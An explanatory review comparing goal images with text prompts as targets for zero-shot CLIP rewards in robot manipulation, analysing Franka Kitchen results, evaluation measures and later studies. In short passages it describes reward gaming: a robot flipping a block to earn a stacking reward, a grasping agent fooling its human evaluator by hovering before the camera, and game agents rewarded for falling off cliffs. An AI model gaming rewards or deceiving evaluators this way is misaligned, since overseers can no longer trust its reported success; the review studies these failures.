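# Goal images versus text prompts as targets for zero-shot CLIP rewards in robot manipulation

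## How CLIP similarity to a sentence or an image becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observation to the next action. In robot manipulation, an arm and gripper move objects, the observation is usually a camera image, and the reward should be high when the task is done, for example when the microwave is open or the peg is in its hole.

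A zero-shot CLIP reward is computed with CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, without further training on the task. A person supplies the target, which is either a text prompt describing the task or its finished state, or a goal image showing the finished state. The reward at any moment is the CLIP similarity between the robot's camera image and the target. The same scene can score quite differently against a text prompt than against a goal image, and researchers have rarely compared the two.

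### Why the goal is hard to write as code

In a simulator, computing a reward is often easy. The program stores the angle of the microwave's hinge, so one line of code can give a reward once the door passes 60 degrees. A real kitchen has no such variable, and *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual substitutes: building a computer vision system to find the objects, writing rules of thumb that work on the pixels of one task, or fitting the surroundings with sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that the first option undercuts the appeal of learning straight from pixels, because the reward then needs the perception pipeline that this approach was meant to avoid. Rope and cloth are harder still, since measuring their full shape would require instruments on every part of the object. *Reinforcement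 Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) starts from this problem.

Even with perfect sensors, the reward condition itself can be wrong. DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a robot that should stack a red Lego block on a blue one. If the reward is for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor, the robot can earn it by flipping the block over. A fuller condition would also specify which face points up and which faces line up with each other, but the programmer has to think of all this beforehand. A picture of the stacked blocks includes these details even if nobody thought of them, while a sentence includes only the ones its writer put in.

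### CLIP's two encoders and what their training compares

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

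$$c(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and their lengths play no part.

The encoders acquire their sense of closeness from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. Training works through them in batches of $N$ pairs. Within a batch there are $N^2$ ways to match an image with a caption; $N$ of them are right and $N^2-N$ are wrong. Write $u_n$ for the embedding of the $n$-th image and $v_n$ for that of its caption. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then, in the form given by Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*,

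$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(c(u_n,v_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(c(u_n,v_m)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(c(v_n,u_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(c(v_n,u_m)/\tau)}\right).$$

For a given image, the first fraction is the right caption's share of the total across all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the right image's share across all $N$ images for a given caption. As matching pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart, both shares approach 1 and the loss approaches zero. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the shares. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.01 and a batch holds just two captions, with invented cosines of 0.30 for the right one and 0.25 for the wrong one, the right caption's share is already above 99 per cent. That gap of 0.05 is plenty for training, but it is rather small for a robot that receives the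 cosine itself as its reward.

Every cosine in the formula compares an image with a text, and none compares two images, such as $u_n$ and $u_m$, or two texts. Mistretta and colleagues stress that the formula therefore doesn't directly constrain distances between images or between texts. Two photographs could each lie 70 degrees from a shared caption, and so be equally similar to it, while lying anywhere from 0 to 140 degrees from each other. Pictures of similar things do tend to end up near each other, but as a side effect of being pulled toward similar captions.

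Goal images did much better than text prompts in the simulated kitchen where researchers tried both, even though CLIP's training would seem to favor text prompts. Scoring against a text prompt compares an image with text, as CLIP was trained to do, while scoring against a goal image compares two images, which it was not trained to do. The modality gap also weakens the case for text prompts, since image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space.

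### The two rewards and the kinds of target

Let $x_t$ be the camera image at time $t$, $\ell$ a text prompt and $g$ a goal image, and let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be the image and text encoders. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{text}}(x_t)=c\big(E_I(x_t),\,E_T(\ell)\big),\qquad R_{\text{image}}(x_t)=c\big(E_I(x_t),\,E_I(g)\big).$$

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats sentence and image targets as a single method with a choice of goal, and in code they differ by one function call. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the text form to train a simulated humanoid with plain prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, tried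 both forms on a robot arm. In either form, the target needs embedding only once, and each step then requires one pass of the image encoder. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, timed this at about 5 milliseconds a frame, compared with about 2 seconds for a model that first writes a caption of the scene.

Goal images differ in where they come from:

- A same-scene goal image comes from the robot's own surroundings, so the background can match almost exactly. Somebody has to carry out the task first to get the picture, though, which as Cui and colleagues remark rather defeats the purpose of an autonomous robot.
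- An other-scene goal image might be an internet photograph of an open microwave. It costs a web search, and the comparison then has to cope with a different microwave in a different kitchen, seen from another angle.
- An image of human hands doing the task can come from ordinary video. Cui and colleagues took theirs from Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of everyday actions recorded on hand-held devices, where the hand often covers part of the object.
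- A sketch is a drawing of the finished state, and it needs neither the object nor a camera.

Text prompts also vary, mainly in whether they describe an action ("open the drawer") or an end state. Zhang and colleagues chose end states such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", because action wording led the captioning models in their comparison to repeat the goal even when nothing had happened yet. CLIP doesn't write captions, so it can't fail this way, but end-state wording seems to suit it better too, because a single camera frame shows a state and not an action.

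### Raw and delta features

The rewards above compare the embeddings as they stand, which Cui and colleagues call raw features. Their alternative, delta features, compares changes. The user supplies a picture of the starting state, $g_0$, along with the goal image $g$, and the robot keeps its own first camera image, $x_0$. With cosine similarity as the measure the two scores are

$$\phi_{\text{raw}}=c\big(E_I(x_t),\,E_I(g)\big),$$

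$$\phi_{\text{delta}}=c\big(E_I(x_t)-E_I(x_0),\;E_I(g)-E_I(g_0)\big).$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two pictures on each side have in common. For example, internet photographs of an open microwave and a closed one are both photographs of a kitchen. Subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared content and leaves something closer to "opened".

An example with invented embeddings of three numbers shows the effect. Let the first number stand for kitchen content, the second for how open the microwave door looks, and the third for how much of the view the robot's arm fills. Real CLIP dimensions have no such tidy meanings. The internet photographs, which contain no robot, are $g_0=(3,0,0)$ with the door closed and $g=(3,2,0)$ with it open. The robot starts at $x_0=(3,0,2)$, door closed and arm partly in view. Two later states compete:

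| State (invented) | Embedding | Change from start | Raw score | Delta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: door open, arm in front of it | (3, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B: door closed, arm drawn back | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0.79 | 0.00 |

For state A the raw score is $(9+2+0)/(\sqrt{19}\cdot\sqrt{13})=0.70$, and for B it is $9/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{13})=0.79$. The raw reward is higher for the closed door only because an image showing little of the robot looks more like the photograph. The delta score, which compares each change with $g-g_0=(0,2,0)$, is much higher for A.

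Because cosine ignores length, comparing delta features with it measures whether the scene has changed in the right direction but not how far. In the same example, a door open by a crack, with embedding $(3,0.2,2)$ and change $(0,0.2,0)$, scores a perfect 1.00, higher than state A. The cosine is also undefined at the very start, when the change is zero. Straight-line (L2) distance between the two changes avoids both problems but brings back sensitivity to scale. Cui and colleagues tried both measures and found that delta features with cosine similarity worked best for images, and delta features with L2 distance worked best for text.

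Text has a delta form as well, in which the user writes two sentences, one for each state. Image editing offers a close relative: *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) defines a "directional" reward as the cosine between the change in the picture's embedding and the change from the source sentence's embedding to the target sentence's. Rocamonde and colleagues use a second, neutral prompt in a related way, which they call goal-baseline regularization. Zhang and colleagues do without a second sentence and use the robot's first frame:

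$$\Phi(x_t)=0.7\,c\big(E_I(x_t),E_T(\ell)\big)-0.3\,c\big(E_I(x_t),E_I(x_0)\big).$$

The second term penalises similarity to the starting image. It compares two images, so this text reward already relies partly on within-modal similarity. It also rewards any visible change from the starting image, including an arm that swings into view and does nothing useful.

### Ways to judge such a reward

The simplest test needs no learning. One labels which recorded frames show the goal reached, then checks whether the reward scores those frames highest. Cui and colleagues report the top-25 success rate, the share of the 25 highest-scored frames that show the goal reached. The baseline is the share of goal frames in the whole dataset, which a random pick would match on average. Neighbouring frames of one recording look nearly alike, so the top 25 can come from just a few attempts, and the rate will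 probably swing between very high and very low values.

Top-25 says nothing about frames further down. For those Cui and colleagues add a measure they call dataset total variation,

$$\text{DTV}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left|\frac{I_i}{\mu}-\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}\right|,$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $I_i$ is 1 if frame $i$ shows the goal and 0 if not, $\mu$ is the number of goal frames and $\phi_i$ is the frame's score. It reaches zero only when the goal frames share the whole of the score equally and every other frame gets nothing.

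Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score rises during an episode, using frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion from each of six successful simulated episodes. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames, compared with about 9 expected by chance. It rose at every step in only two episodes, but the last frame scored higher than the first in all six. The score is therefore usable for detecting whether a task is done, but unreliable for measuring progress towards completion.

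A second approach correlates the reward with the true one, where the true one exists or people have labelled the states. Rocamonde and colleagues use the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). For tasks whose true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, it reduces to

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

with $\rho$ the ordinary Pearson correlation between the CLIP reward and the true reward. Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives about 0.71 and perfect disagreement gives 1. The value depends on which states go into the correlation.

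The last and most demanding test is to train a policy on the reward and count how often it succeeds by an independent standard. *CoRe* (2026) does this for seven reward methods, including CLIP similarity. It trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on real UR5 arms across five tasks, with twenty repeats of each method. The results of such a test depend on the quality of both the reward and the learning algorithm. It also matters whether the CLIP reward was used alone. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, report faster learning with theirs, but they added it to an existing hand-written reward.

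### Why a good ranking does not guarantee a good policy

The tests can give conflicting results within a single paper. Cui and colleagues ranked whole recordings by their similarity scores and trained a further reward model on that ranking. With CLIP embeddings, this model ordered between 72 and 86 per cent of pairs of clips as the true reward would, depending on the task. Yet policies trained on these learned rewards beat behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and so had the advantage of seeing them, in only two of five tasks. In another experiment, with internet photographs as goal images and a different learning algorithm, a policy trained on the similarity scores reached 91 per cent of expert performance, against 81 per cent for cloning.

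Rocamonde and colleagues saw something similar with the kneeling humanoid. Across four CLIP models of increasing size, the EPIC distance to human labels improved smoothly, but the success rate of the trained policies was 0, 0, 0 and then 100 per cent. No one could have predicted from the EPIC distances where that jump would occur.

A policy has to reach the goal from wherever it starts, so the reward needs to rise along the way. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in driving a car to the top of a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place even with the cartoonish default graphics. That reward might well have passed a top-25 test, but it was badly shaped on the slopes, and training failed until they gave the hill and car realistic textures.

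The other reason is that a learning robot generates its own frames, while a ranking test uses a fixed set. The robot will visit states that nobody recorded, and it returns to those that score well even when the score is wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied such false positives in video games and a navigation task. They rewarded agents using models that were fine-tuned for each environment to compare behaviour with written instructions. In the navigation task, agents with these rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent without them. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. To compare false positives with false negatives, Huang and colleagues then added controlled errors to an otherwise correct artificial reward. Leaving out some deserved rewards did less harm than adding small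 undeserved ones across the map. Their explanation is that an undeserved reward makes a state look nearer to the goal than it is, and the agent must later undo what it did to reach that state.

None of those experiments involved a robot arm or a goal image, so it is uncertain how strongly the result carries over. But the mechanism does not depend on whether the target is a sentence or an image. DeepMind describes a grasping agent that fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object. A CLIP reward from one camera is limited to the same view and is worse than a person at interpreting it. Cui and colleagues found that their scores changed when the arm blocked the object and when the viewpoint changed.

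The obvious defence is to give a reward only for high scores. *VLAW* (2026) does this with a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether a video shows success. The model's yes-or-no answers gave too many false positives, so *VLAW* counted a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which reduced them markedly. A CLIP score is a cosine similarity, not a probability, and nothing in CLIP determines the score at which a microwave counts as open. Huang and colleagues sensibly set their threshold from examples of known successes, but this requires labelled examples, which a zero-shot reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

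## Goal images and text compared directly in a simulated kitchen

Only one study, by Cui and colleagues (2022), seems to have scored the same robot images with the same CLIP encoder against both goal images and text prompts. About 91 per cent of the top-ranked frames showed the finished task when the target was a picture from the robot's own kitchen, compared with about 10 per cent when it was a text prompt, which is roughly what picking frames at random would give. This is strong evidence that goal images work in that kitchen, but weaker evidence that text can't, because Cui and colleagues report very little about how they set up the text condition.

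The comparison was a by-product of a study in which Cui and colleagues asked whether people could give a robot goals in forms that are easier to produce than a photograph of the completed task, and which pretrained encoder would handle such goals best. They called their framework ZeST, for zero-shot task specification. Its main result, a 14-fold improvement over random picking, is for internet images. The top-25 success rates for text appear only in the appendix, without comment on how low they are. Rocamonde and colleagues later described the study only as using CLIP rewards from a goal image.

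### The recordings, targets and encoders

Franka Kitchen is a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm can open a microwave, open cabinet doors and turn stove knobs. To get recordings, Cui and colleagues trained expert policies with reinforcement learning, then added varying amounts of random noise to their actions so that some attempts succeeded and others failed. This mixture matters because if every recording ended in success, a score that only rose with time would look like a good reward.

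The study's description lists five tasks: turning on the top and bottom burner knobs, and opening the microwave, the hinged door and the sliding door. The results have six columns, apparently because there are two hinged doors, labelled "ldoor" and "rdoor". A later study in the same simulator describes "ldoor" as the left door, so the description probably counts both hinged doors as one task.

Cui and colleagues ranked frames in two kinds of dataset. The narrow dataset contains attempts at a single task, so a good score for the microwave task only has to separate frames with the door open from frames with it closed. The diverse dataset contains attempts at all the tasks, so a good score must also be low for frames in which the robot completed a different task. The diverse dataset is closer to what a robot would face if it searched its own past experience for an image of the goal.

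There were four kinds of target: same-scene goal images, internet photographs, hand drawings and text. The internet collection had 50 samples per task for the starting and finished states, and the method can use many of them at once. For each goal image $g^{(k)}$ it finds the starting image $g_0^{(k)}$ with the most similar embedding and computes the delta score for that pair. The final score is the average over all $K$ goal images:

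$$\phi(x_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c\big(E_I(x_t)-E_I(x_0),\;E_I(g^{(k)})-E_I(g_0^{(k)})\big).$$

Pairing each photograph of an open microwave with one of a similar-looking closed microwave cancels more of the background in the subtraction. Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd photograph. Cui and colleagues found that more images generally gave better results, but the number needed for a given level of performance varied between tasks.

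The comparison used ResNet50, MoCo and CLIP as encoders. ResNet50 was trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and MoCo was trained on the same collection without the labels. Only CLIP can embed a sentence, so the text results come from a single encoder.

### Results with one task at a time

These are CLIP's top-25 success rates (%) in the narrow dataset. The last row gives the random baseline, which is the share of goal frames.

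| Target | Knob 2 | Knob 3 | Left door | Right door | Sliding door | Microwave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene image | 100.0 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| Internet images | 13.3 | 17.7 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 60.7 |
| Drawings | 23.0 | 24.5 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 41.9 |
| Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Random pick | 4.9 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

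Text prompts clearly beat the random rate on the right door, beat it slightly on the left door, and fell below it on the other four tasks. Nearly all of their average comes from the right door; the other five tasks average 2.6 per cent. Internet images beat text prompts on every task, even though they show different kitchens.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between doors and knobs. Internet images averaged 83 per cent on the microwave and the three cabinet doors, but less than 16 per cent on the two knobs. Same-scene images scored 98 and 100 per cent on the knobs, so CLIP's image encoder can detect a turned knob. It seems to have trouble matching that small change to a photograph of a different stove. Opening a door changes much more of the picture, and open doors probably look more alike across kitchens.

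A same-scene goal image doesn't really need CLIP. With same-scene images, ResNet50 reached 77.7 per cent and MoCo 86.8 per cent, though neither was trained on captions. CLIP's advantage was larger with internet images, where ResNet50 reached 29.9 per cent and MoCo 43.3 per cent, but CLIP lost that lead on real video of human hands. The same-scene result, the clearest in the study, therefore comes mostly from comparing images with images, whatever the encoder, while the internet-image result depends more on what CLIP learned.

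Cui and colleagues checked whether delta features simply reward a big change in the picture, such as the arm swinging across it. For the microwave, using CLIP embeddings, they found that large pixel differences did not correspond to high similarity scores.

### Mixed tasks, and two settings where the advantage shrinks

Cui and colleagues repeated the ranking in other settings. The table gives CLIP's average top-25 success rates in per cent, with the study's own labels for the settings:

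| Target | Narrow (SGSD) | Diverse (SGDD) | Action selection (ASDD) | DGSD | DGDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene image | 90.8 | 77.3 | 94.0 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Internet images | 60.7 | 37.0 | 63.9 | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| Drawings | 41.9 | 16.7 | 51.7 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| Text | 9.8 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

In the diverse dataset, text scored zero on all six tasks, which is only slightly below the random rate. Internet images reached 37.0 per cent on this dataset, the 14-fold improvement over random, so the random rate must have been about 2.6 per cent. At that rate, a random list of 25 frames would contain fewer than one goal frame on average, so a zero is hardly surprising.

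Image targets also did worse on some tasks. Same-scene images fell from 98 per cent to zero on knob 3 but stayed at 100 per cent on knob 2. With internet images, CLIP scored 100 per cent on the left door and zero on the right door, where it had scored 84 per cent when only right-door recordings were present, possibly because the left door's frames ranked highest for both targets. An internet photograph of an open cabinet shows that a door is open but gives little indication of which door in this kitchen the user means. A few words could specify the door, though nothing in the text results suggests that CLIP made use of them.

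Action selection is a less strict test because it only requires finding a pair of frames whose change matches the change in the target. Cui and colleagues also counted semantically equivalent actions as correct, since they wanted pictures of an opening cabinet to be able to specify opening a microwave. With internet images, the result for the right-hand door rose from zero in the diverse dataset to 98.4 per cent here, as one would expect if CLIP had been finding the wrong door.

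Text rose to 18.0 per cent, almost entirely because of a perfect score on knob 2, where internet images scored only 8.8 per cent. On the other five tasks text averaged 1.6 per cent. The knob 2 result looks more like luck than a sign that text specifies this kind of goal well, since text had scored zero on knob 2 in both the narrow and the diverse dataset, and its one good task in the narrow dataset, the right door, fell to zero. The 11.4 per cent random rate is not a valid comparison here either, because accepting equivalent actions changes how many answers count as correct.

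The last two columns are hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues don't spell out the abbreviations. The final letters probably separate single-task from diverse data, and the first letters may mean "same goal" and "different goal", but that is a guess. The change from SGSD to DGSD cut the success rate of same-scene images by 73 points and left that of text about the same. In DGDD, which Cui and colleagues call the hardest setting, internet images led text by only 1.6 points. Each did better on two tasks, and they tied on two others. The large advantage of goal images therefore depends on a condition that the study doesn't name. If the first letters do refer to same and different goals, the condition is that the target shows the same goal as the recordings, which would be easy to meet in practice.

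### Training a policy on internet-image rewards

Cui and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from existing recordings. They trained a decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from what has happened so far and the reward still to be collected. After training, it can be given a high reward as input to make it predict actions that go with that reward. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which copies good and bad attempts alike.

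With internet images as targets, the decision transformer reached 90.77 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 80.67 for cloning and an average of 81.19 for the recordings themselves. Using the rewards therefore closed about half of the gap between cloning and the expert. The goal images had been selected for high similarity, so the result may be lower with a few arbitrary photographs.

The comparison includes no policy trained on text rewards. It also lacks a decision transformer with meaningless rewards, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rewards and how much from the different kind of model. Such a control would also indicate how much a bad target can hurt. A decision transformer that finds no useful information in its reward should behave much like cloning, so an uninformative text reward might still have given a policy at around 80 per cent. The difference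 between goal images and text in this test could easily have been ten points rather than fifty.

The reward models that Cui and colleagues trained on ranked recordings also suggest that large differences in top-25 success can shrink a good deal after a further stage of learning based on the scores. Averaged over the six tasks, the best accuracy of these models was 77.8 per cent with ResNet50 embeddings, 76.5 with MoCo and 77.9 with CLIP. These are practically the same, although CLIP had been twice as good as ResNet50 at picking goal frames from internet images. Cui and colleagues don't state which targets they used for this experiment, so it can't establish whether the same is true of text targets.

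### How much of the difference could be chance

Neighbouring frames look alike, so a single recording could fill a whole top-25 list. Cui and colleagues averaged over several starting images and targets, which helps, but the same recordings may rank highest each time.

A pessimistic way to allow for this is to treat each list as a single random pick, which either hits the goal or misses. With the random rates of the narrow dataset, the chance of missing on all six tasks is

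$$0.951\times 0.891\times 0.943\times 0.947\times 0.666\times 0.920\approx 0.46.$$

A target with no information would thus get at least one task right a little more than half the time. Text partly succeeded on one task out of six, which is compatible with chance. The averages, 9.8 per cent for text and 11.4 per cent for random, therefore can't show that text is worse than random.

The same assumption hardly dents the image results. Same-scene images scored above 90 per cent on five tasks, and the chance of five single picks all landing on those goals is

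$$0.049\times 0.109\times 0.057\times 0.053\times 0.080\approx 0.0000013,$$

or about one in 775,000. Internet images did well on four tasks, which would happen by luck well under 1 per cent of the time. They also beat text on all six tasks of the narrow dataset, and if the two targets were equally good, one or the other would sweep six tasks only once in 32 times. That is weaker evidence, but it uses only which target won each task and ignores that the margin was 69 points or more on three of them.

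### Whether text had a fair test

The way the experiment treated text might still explain the difference, although luck can't. The biggest unknown is the wording, because Cui and colleagues don't print their text prompts. Their running example, "open the microwave", is an instruction, and a reader can't tell whether they also tried describing the finished state or using more than one sentence per task. They averaged over up to 50 internet images and report that this improved the scores. Averaging over many wordings might have helped text too.

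Cui and colleagues also give no example of the starting description that delta features need, so it is unclear what they used. "The microwave is closed" seems the obvious choice. If they used something vaguer, the subtraction could have removed the wrong content or added noise.

The distance measure is a more definite handicap for text, though perhaps not a serious one. Cui and colleagues had found that, for text, L2 distance worked better than cosine similarity. Their notes on the top-25 results mention only cosine similarity, and nothing marks the text rows as an exception, so text was probably scored with cosine similarity too.

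Would L2 have rescued it? Write $\Delta x$ for the change in the robot's view, $\Delta\ell$ for the change from the starting sentence to the goal sentence, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. Then

$$\|\Delta x-\Delta\ell\|^2=\|\Delta x\|^2+\|\Delta\ell\|^2-2\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta\ell\|\cos\theta.$$

A frame in which nothing has happened has $\Delta x=0$, so its squared distance is $\|\Delta\ell\|^2$. Any other frame comes closer than that only if

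$$\|\Delta x\|<2\,\|\Delta\ell\|\cos\theta.$$

When the image change and the text change are equally long, L2 distance ranks the open microwave above the untouched kitchen only if the cosine between the two changes exceeds 0.5. If the cosine is only 0.1, the untouched kitchen ranks higher, however well the door has opened. L2 distance thus tends to favour frames where little has moved unless the two changes point in much the same direction, and in that case cosine similarity should do reasonably well too.

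The finding that L2 suits text better is also open to some doubt, because it rests on dataset total variation, which divides each score by the sum of all the scores. Cosines between changes can be negative, so their sum can fall close to zero and make the measure very large. For example, if four frames had cosines of 0.05, −0.04, 0.03 and −0.02, the sum would be 0.02 and the first frame's share of it would be 2.5. Distances avoid this problem because they are never negative. Part of L2's apparent advantage may therefore come from how the measure is calculated, unless Cui and colleagues rescaled the cosines first.

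The encoder's age may also have limited the success rate with text. Cui and colleagues don't name the CLIP model they used, but any model available to them is now more than four years old, and Rocamonde and colleagues got better text rewards from larger CLIP models. A newer encoder might also improve the image scores, so it could raise the success rate with text without changing which target performs better.

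These doubts don't affect the goal-image scores, but the choice of tasks limits how far those scores generalize. Doors and knobs look clearly different once the robot succeeds. Cui and colleagues concede that their method needs such a change and doesn't suit goals defined by position, such as putting a cup in a certain spot. They add that the arm often has to be removed from the camera's view. In multi-stage furniture assembly, the CLIP scores rose as the assembly neared the final goal but didn't show when each stage was complete.

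### Later studies

The closest thing to a repeat of the kitchen study is *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), published a year later. They started from CLIP's weights and trained them further on some 90,000 annotated video segments of people working in kitchens. The resulting model accepts a goal image or a sentence. On videos of robots, which it had not been trained on, its measured distance to the goal tended to fall as the task progressed for both kinds of target, but less smoothly for sentences. Ma and colleagues attribute this to imperfect grounding of language, meaning that the model links words to images less reliably than it links images to each other. Like the kitchen study, this result favors goal images, but it suggests a much smaller difference. It comes from plotted curves, and the model is no longer zero-shot CLIP.

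Ma and colleagues also tested unmodified CLIP with text, and they do list their prompts for Franka Kitchen: "open microwave", "slide cabinet", "open left door", "turn on stove" and "switch on light". A planner searched for action sequences that a reward model scored highly. The reward for each step was the increase in similarity to the goal,

$$R(x_t,x_{t+1})=S(x_{t+1},\ell)-S(x_t,\ell),$$

where $S$ is a scaled cosine similarity between the image and the sentence. Added up over a sequence, everything cancels except the last similarity minus the first, so the planner is in effect looking for the final frame that best matches the sentence. This resembles a top-25 test in which the robot makes its own frames.

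CLIP's success rate was 0 per cent in Franka Kitchen, compared with 18.2 per cent in MetaWorld, a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The kitchen result confirms that text can fail there with plain, published prompts, but the planning problem was hard for every reward model. The best of nine reached 20.0 per cent, and the *LIV* model reached 1.3 per cent before any training on the kitchen itself. The results don't include goal images, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

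Text prompts worked considerably better after further training. When Ma and colleagues used their own method to fine-tune CLIP on recordings from each environment, the success rate with text prompts rose to 15.2 per cent in Franka Kitchen and 45.3 per cent in MetaWorld. Fine-tuning with CLIP's original training objective gave 3.2 and 30.7 per cent. The kitchen recordings were 250 demonstrations, 50 for each task. That is not a huge amount of data, but collecting it gives up the main attraction of a zero-shot reward. Rocamonde and colleagues note that the first successful CLIP text reward for manipulation also required fine-tuning, in that case of the image encoder on a carefully prepared robotics dataset.

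*VIP* (2022), earlier work led by Ma, contains an image version of the planning test. It specified every Franka Kitchen task with a goal image, and *LIV* follows its procedure closely. But *VIP* has no text condition, and even together the two studies don't compare goal images and text on one set of tasks.

*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) plots results for both kinds of target together. Agents rewarded by CLIP similarity to a text prompt collected little reward on any of the simulated tasks, while real goal images served as the upper bound. On recorded episodes, the text score did not track progress, whereas the signal from real goal images rose almost steadily. But the goal images were used in a different learning method, one that trains on a set of example goals, rather than simply being compared with the camera image by CLIP.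 Both the method and the target changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to each.

The only direct CLIP comparison of image and text targets is now four years old, and it favours images. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that scores both with the same newer encoder on manipulation tasks, although the appendix of a paper on another topic may contain one. The 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers only text, and its CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, belongs to the original 2021 family. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of models that score a robot's progress on a task, finds that most of them take goals as language, mainly because sentences are easy to encode and fit existing models. It also describes goal images as the more direct specification because they can capture physical detail that is hard to put into words.

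## The case for goal images

A goal image can specify details that a short text prompt leaves open. "Open the microwave" could mean opening the door to 30 degrees or 90, while a photograph shows the intended angle. A photograph can also show where on a plate to put a melon. The user doesn't have to guess which wording will work with the encoder, and the same encoder processes both the goal and the robot's camera image. The experiments mostly support these arguments, but the best policies came from encoders trained on video, so the results are stronger evidence for goal images in general than for goal images scored with plain CLIP.

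The argument about the shared encoder is easiest to see in the general formula that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives for rewards based on distance to a goal:

$$R(s,g)=-d\big(\phi(s),\psi(g)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ maps the current state, and $\psi$ the goal, into a common space where $d$ measures the distance between them. With a text prompt, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are different networks, and the reward is only as good as their alignment from training. A goal image can be encoded by the same network as the current state. If that network encodes the flat lighting of a simulated kitchen poorly, it will probably do so for both images, and much of the error should cancel.

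An image's embedding may not preserve an angle or position that the image shows. Cui and colleagues exclude goals defined by position, so the melon on the plate is a weaker example than the microwave.

### RoboCLIP: a whole video as the target

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the robot's whole attempt with a sentence or a single video of the task. Its encoder is S3D, not CLIP, despite the name. S3D is a video model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips, with descriptions, of people doing everyday things. It turns 32 frames into one embedding, so it can represent a movement as well as a scene.

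An episode lasts 128 steps, which the method thins out to 32 frames. If $z^v$ is the embedding of that video and $z^d$ the embedding of the target, the reward is

$$r(t)=\begin{cases}0, & t<T\\ z^d\cdot z^v, & t=T\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the last step. The robot gets no feedback during the episode and a single score at the end. The score is a plain scalar product, so unlike a cosine it also depends on the lengths of the embeddings.

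Sontakke and colleagues first tested S3D on the MetaWorld tabletop tasks. They recorded ten videos per task, showing varying degrees of success, and correlated the S3D score with the true reward for every pairing of a task with a description. The correct description gave the highest correlation for each task. They then used text targets to train agents to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. Before any training on the true reward, these agents earned more than twice as much of it as agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL were given the exact positions of objects, but they had only one demonstration each and normally need many.

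So text can work in a simulator that suits the encoder. The prompts also show the problem of wording, since the one for closing the door was "robot closing black box". With text rewards, the robot didn't fully complete two harder tasks, pushing a coffee cup and opening a tap. Fine-tuning on one robot demonstration then improved performance by about 200 per cent.

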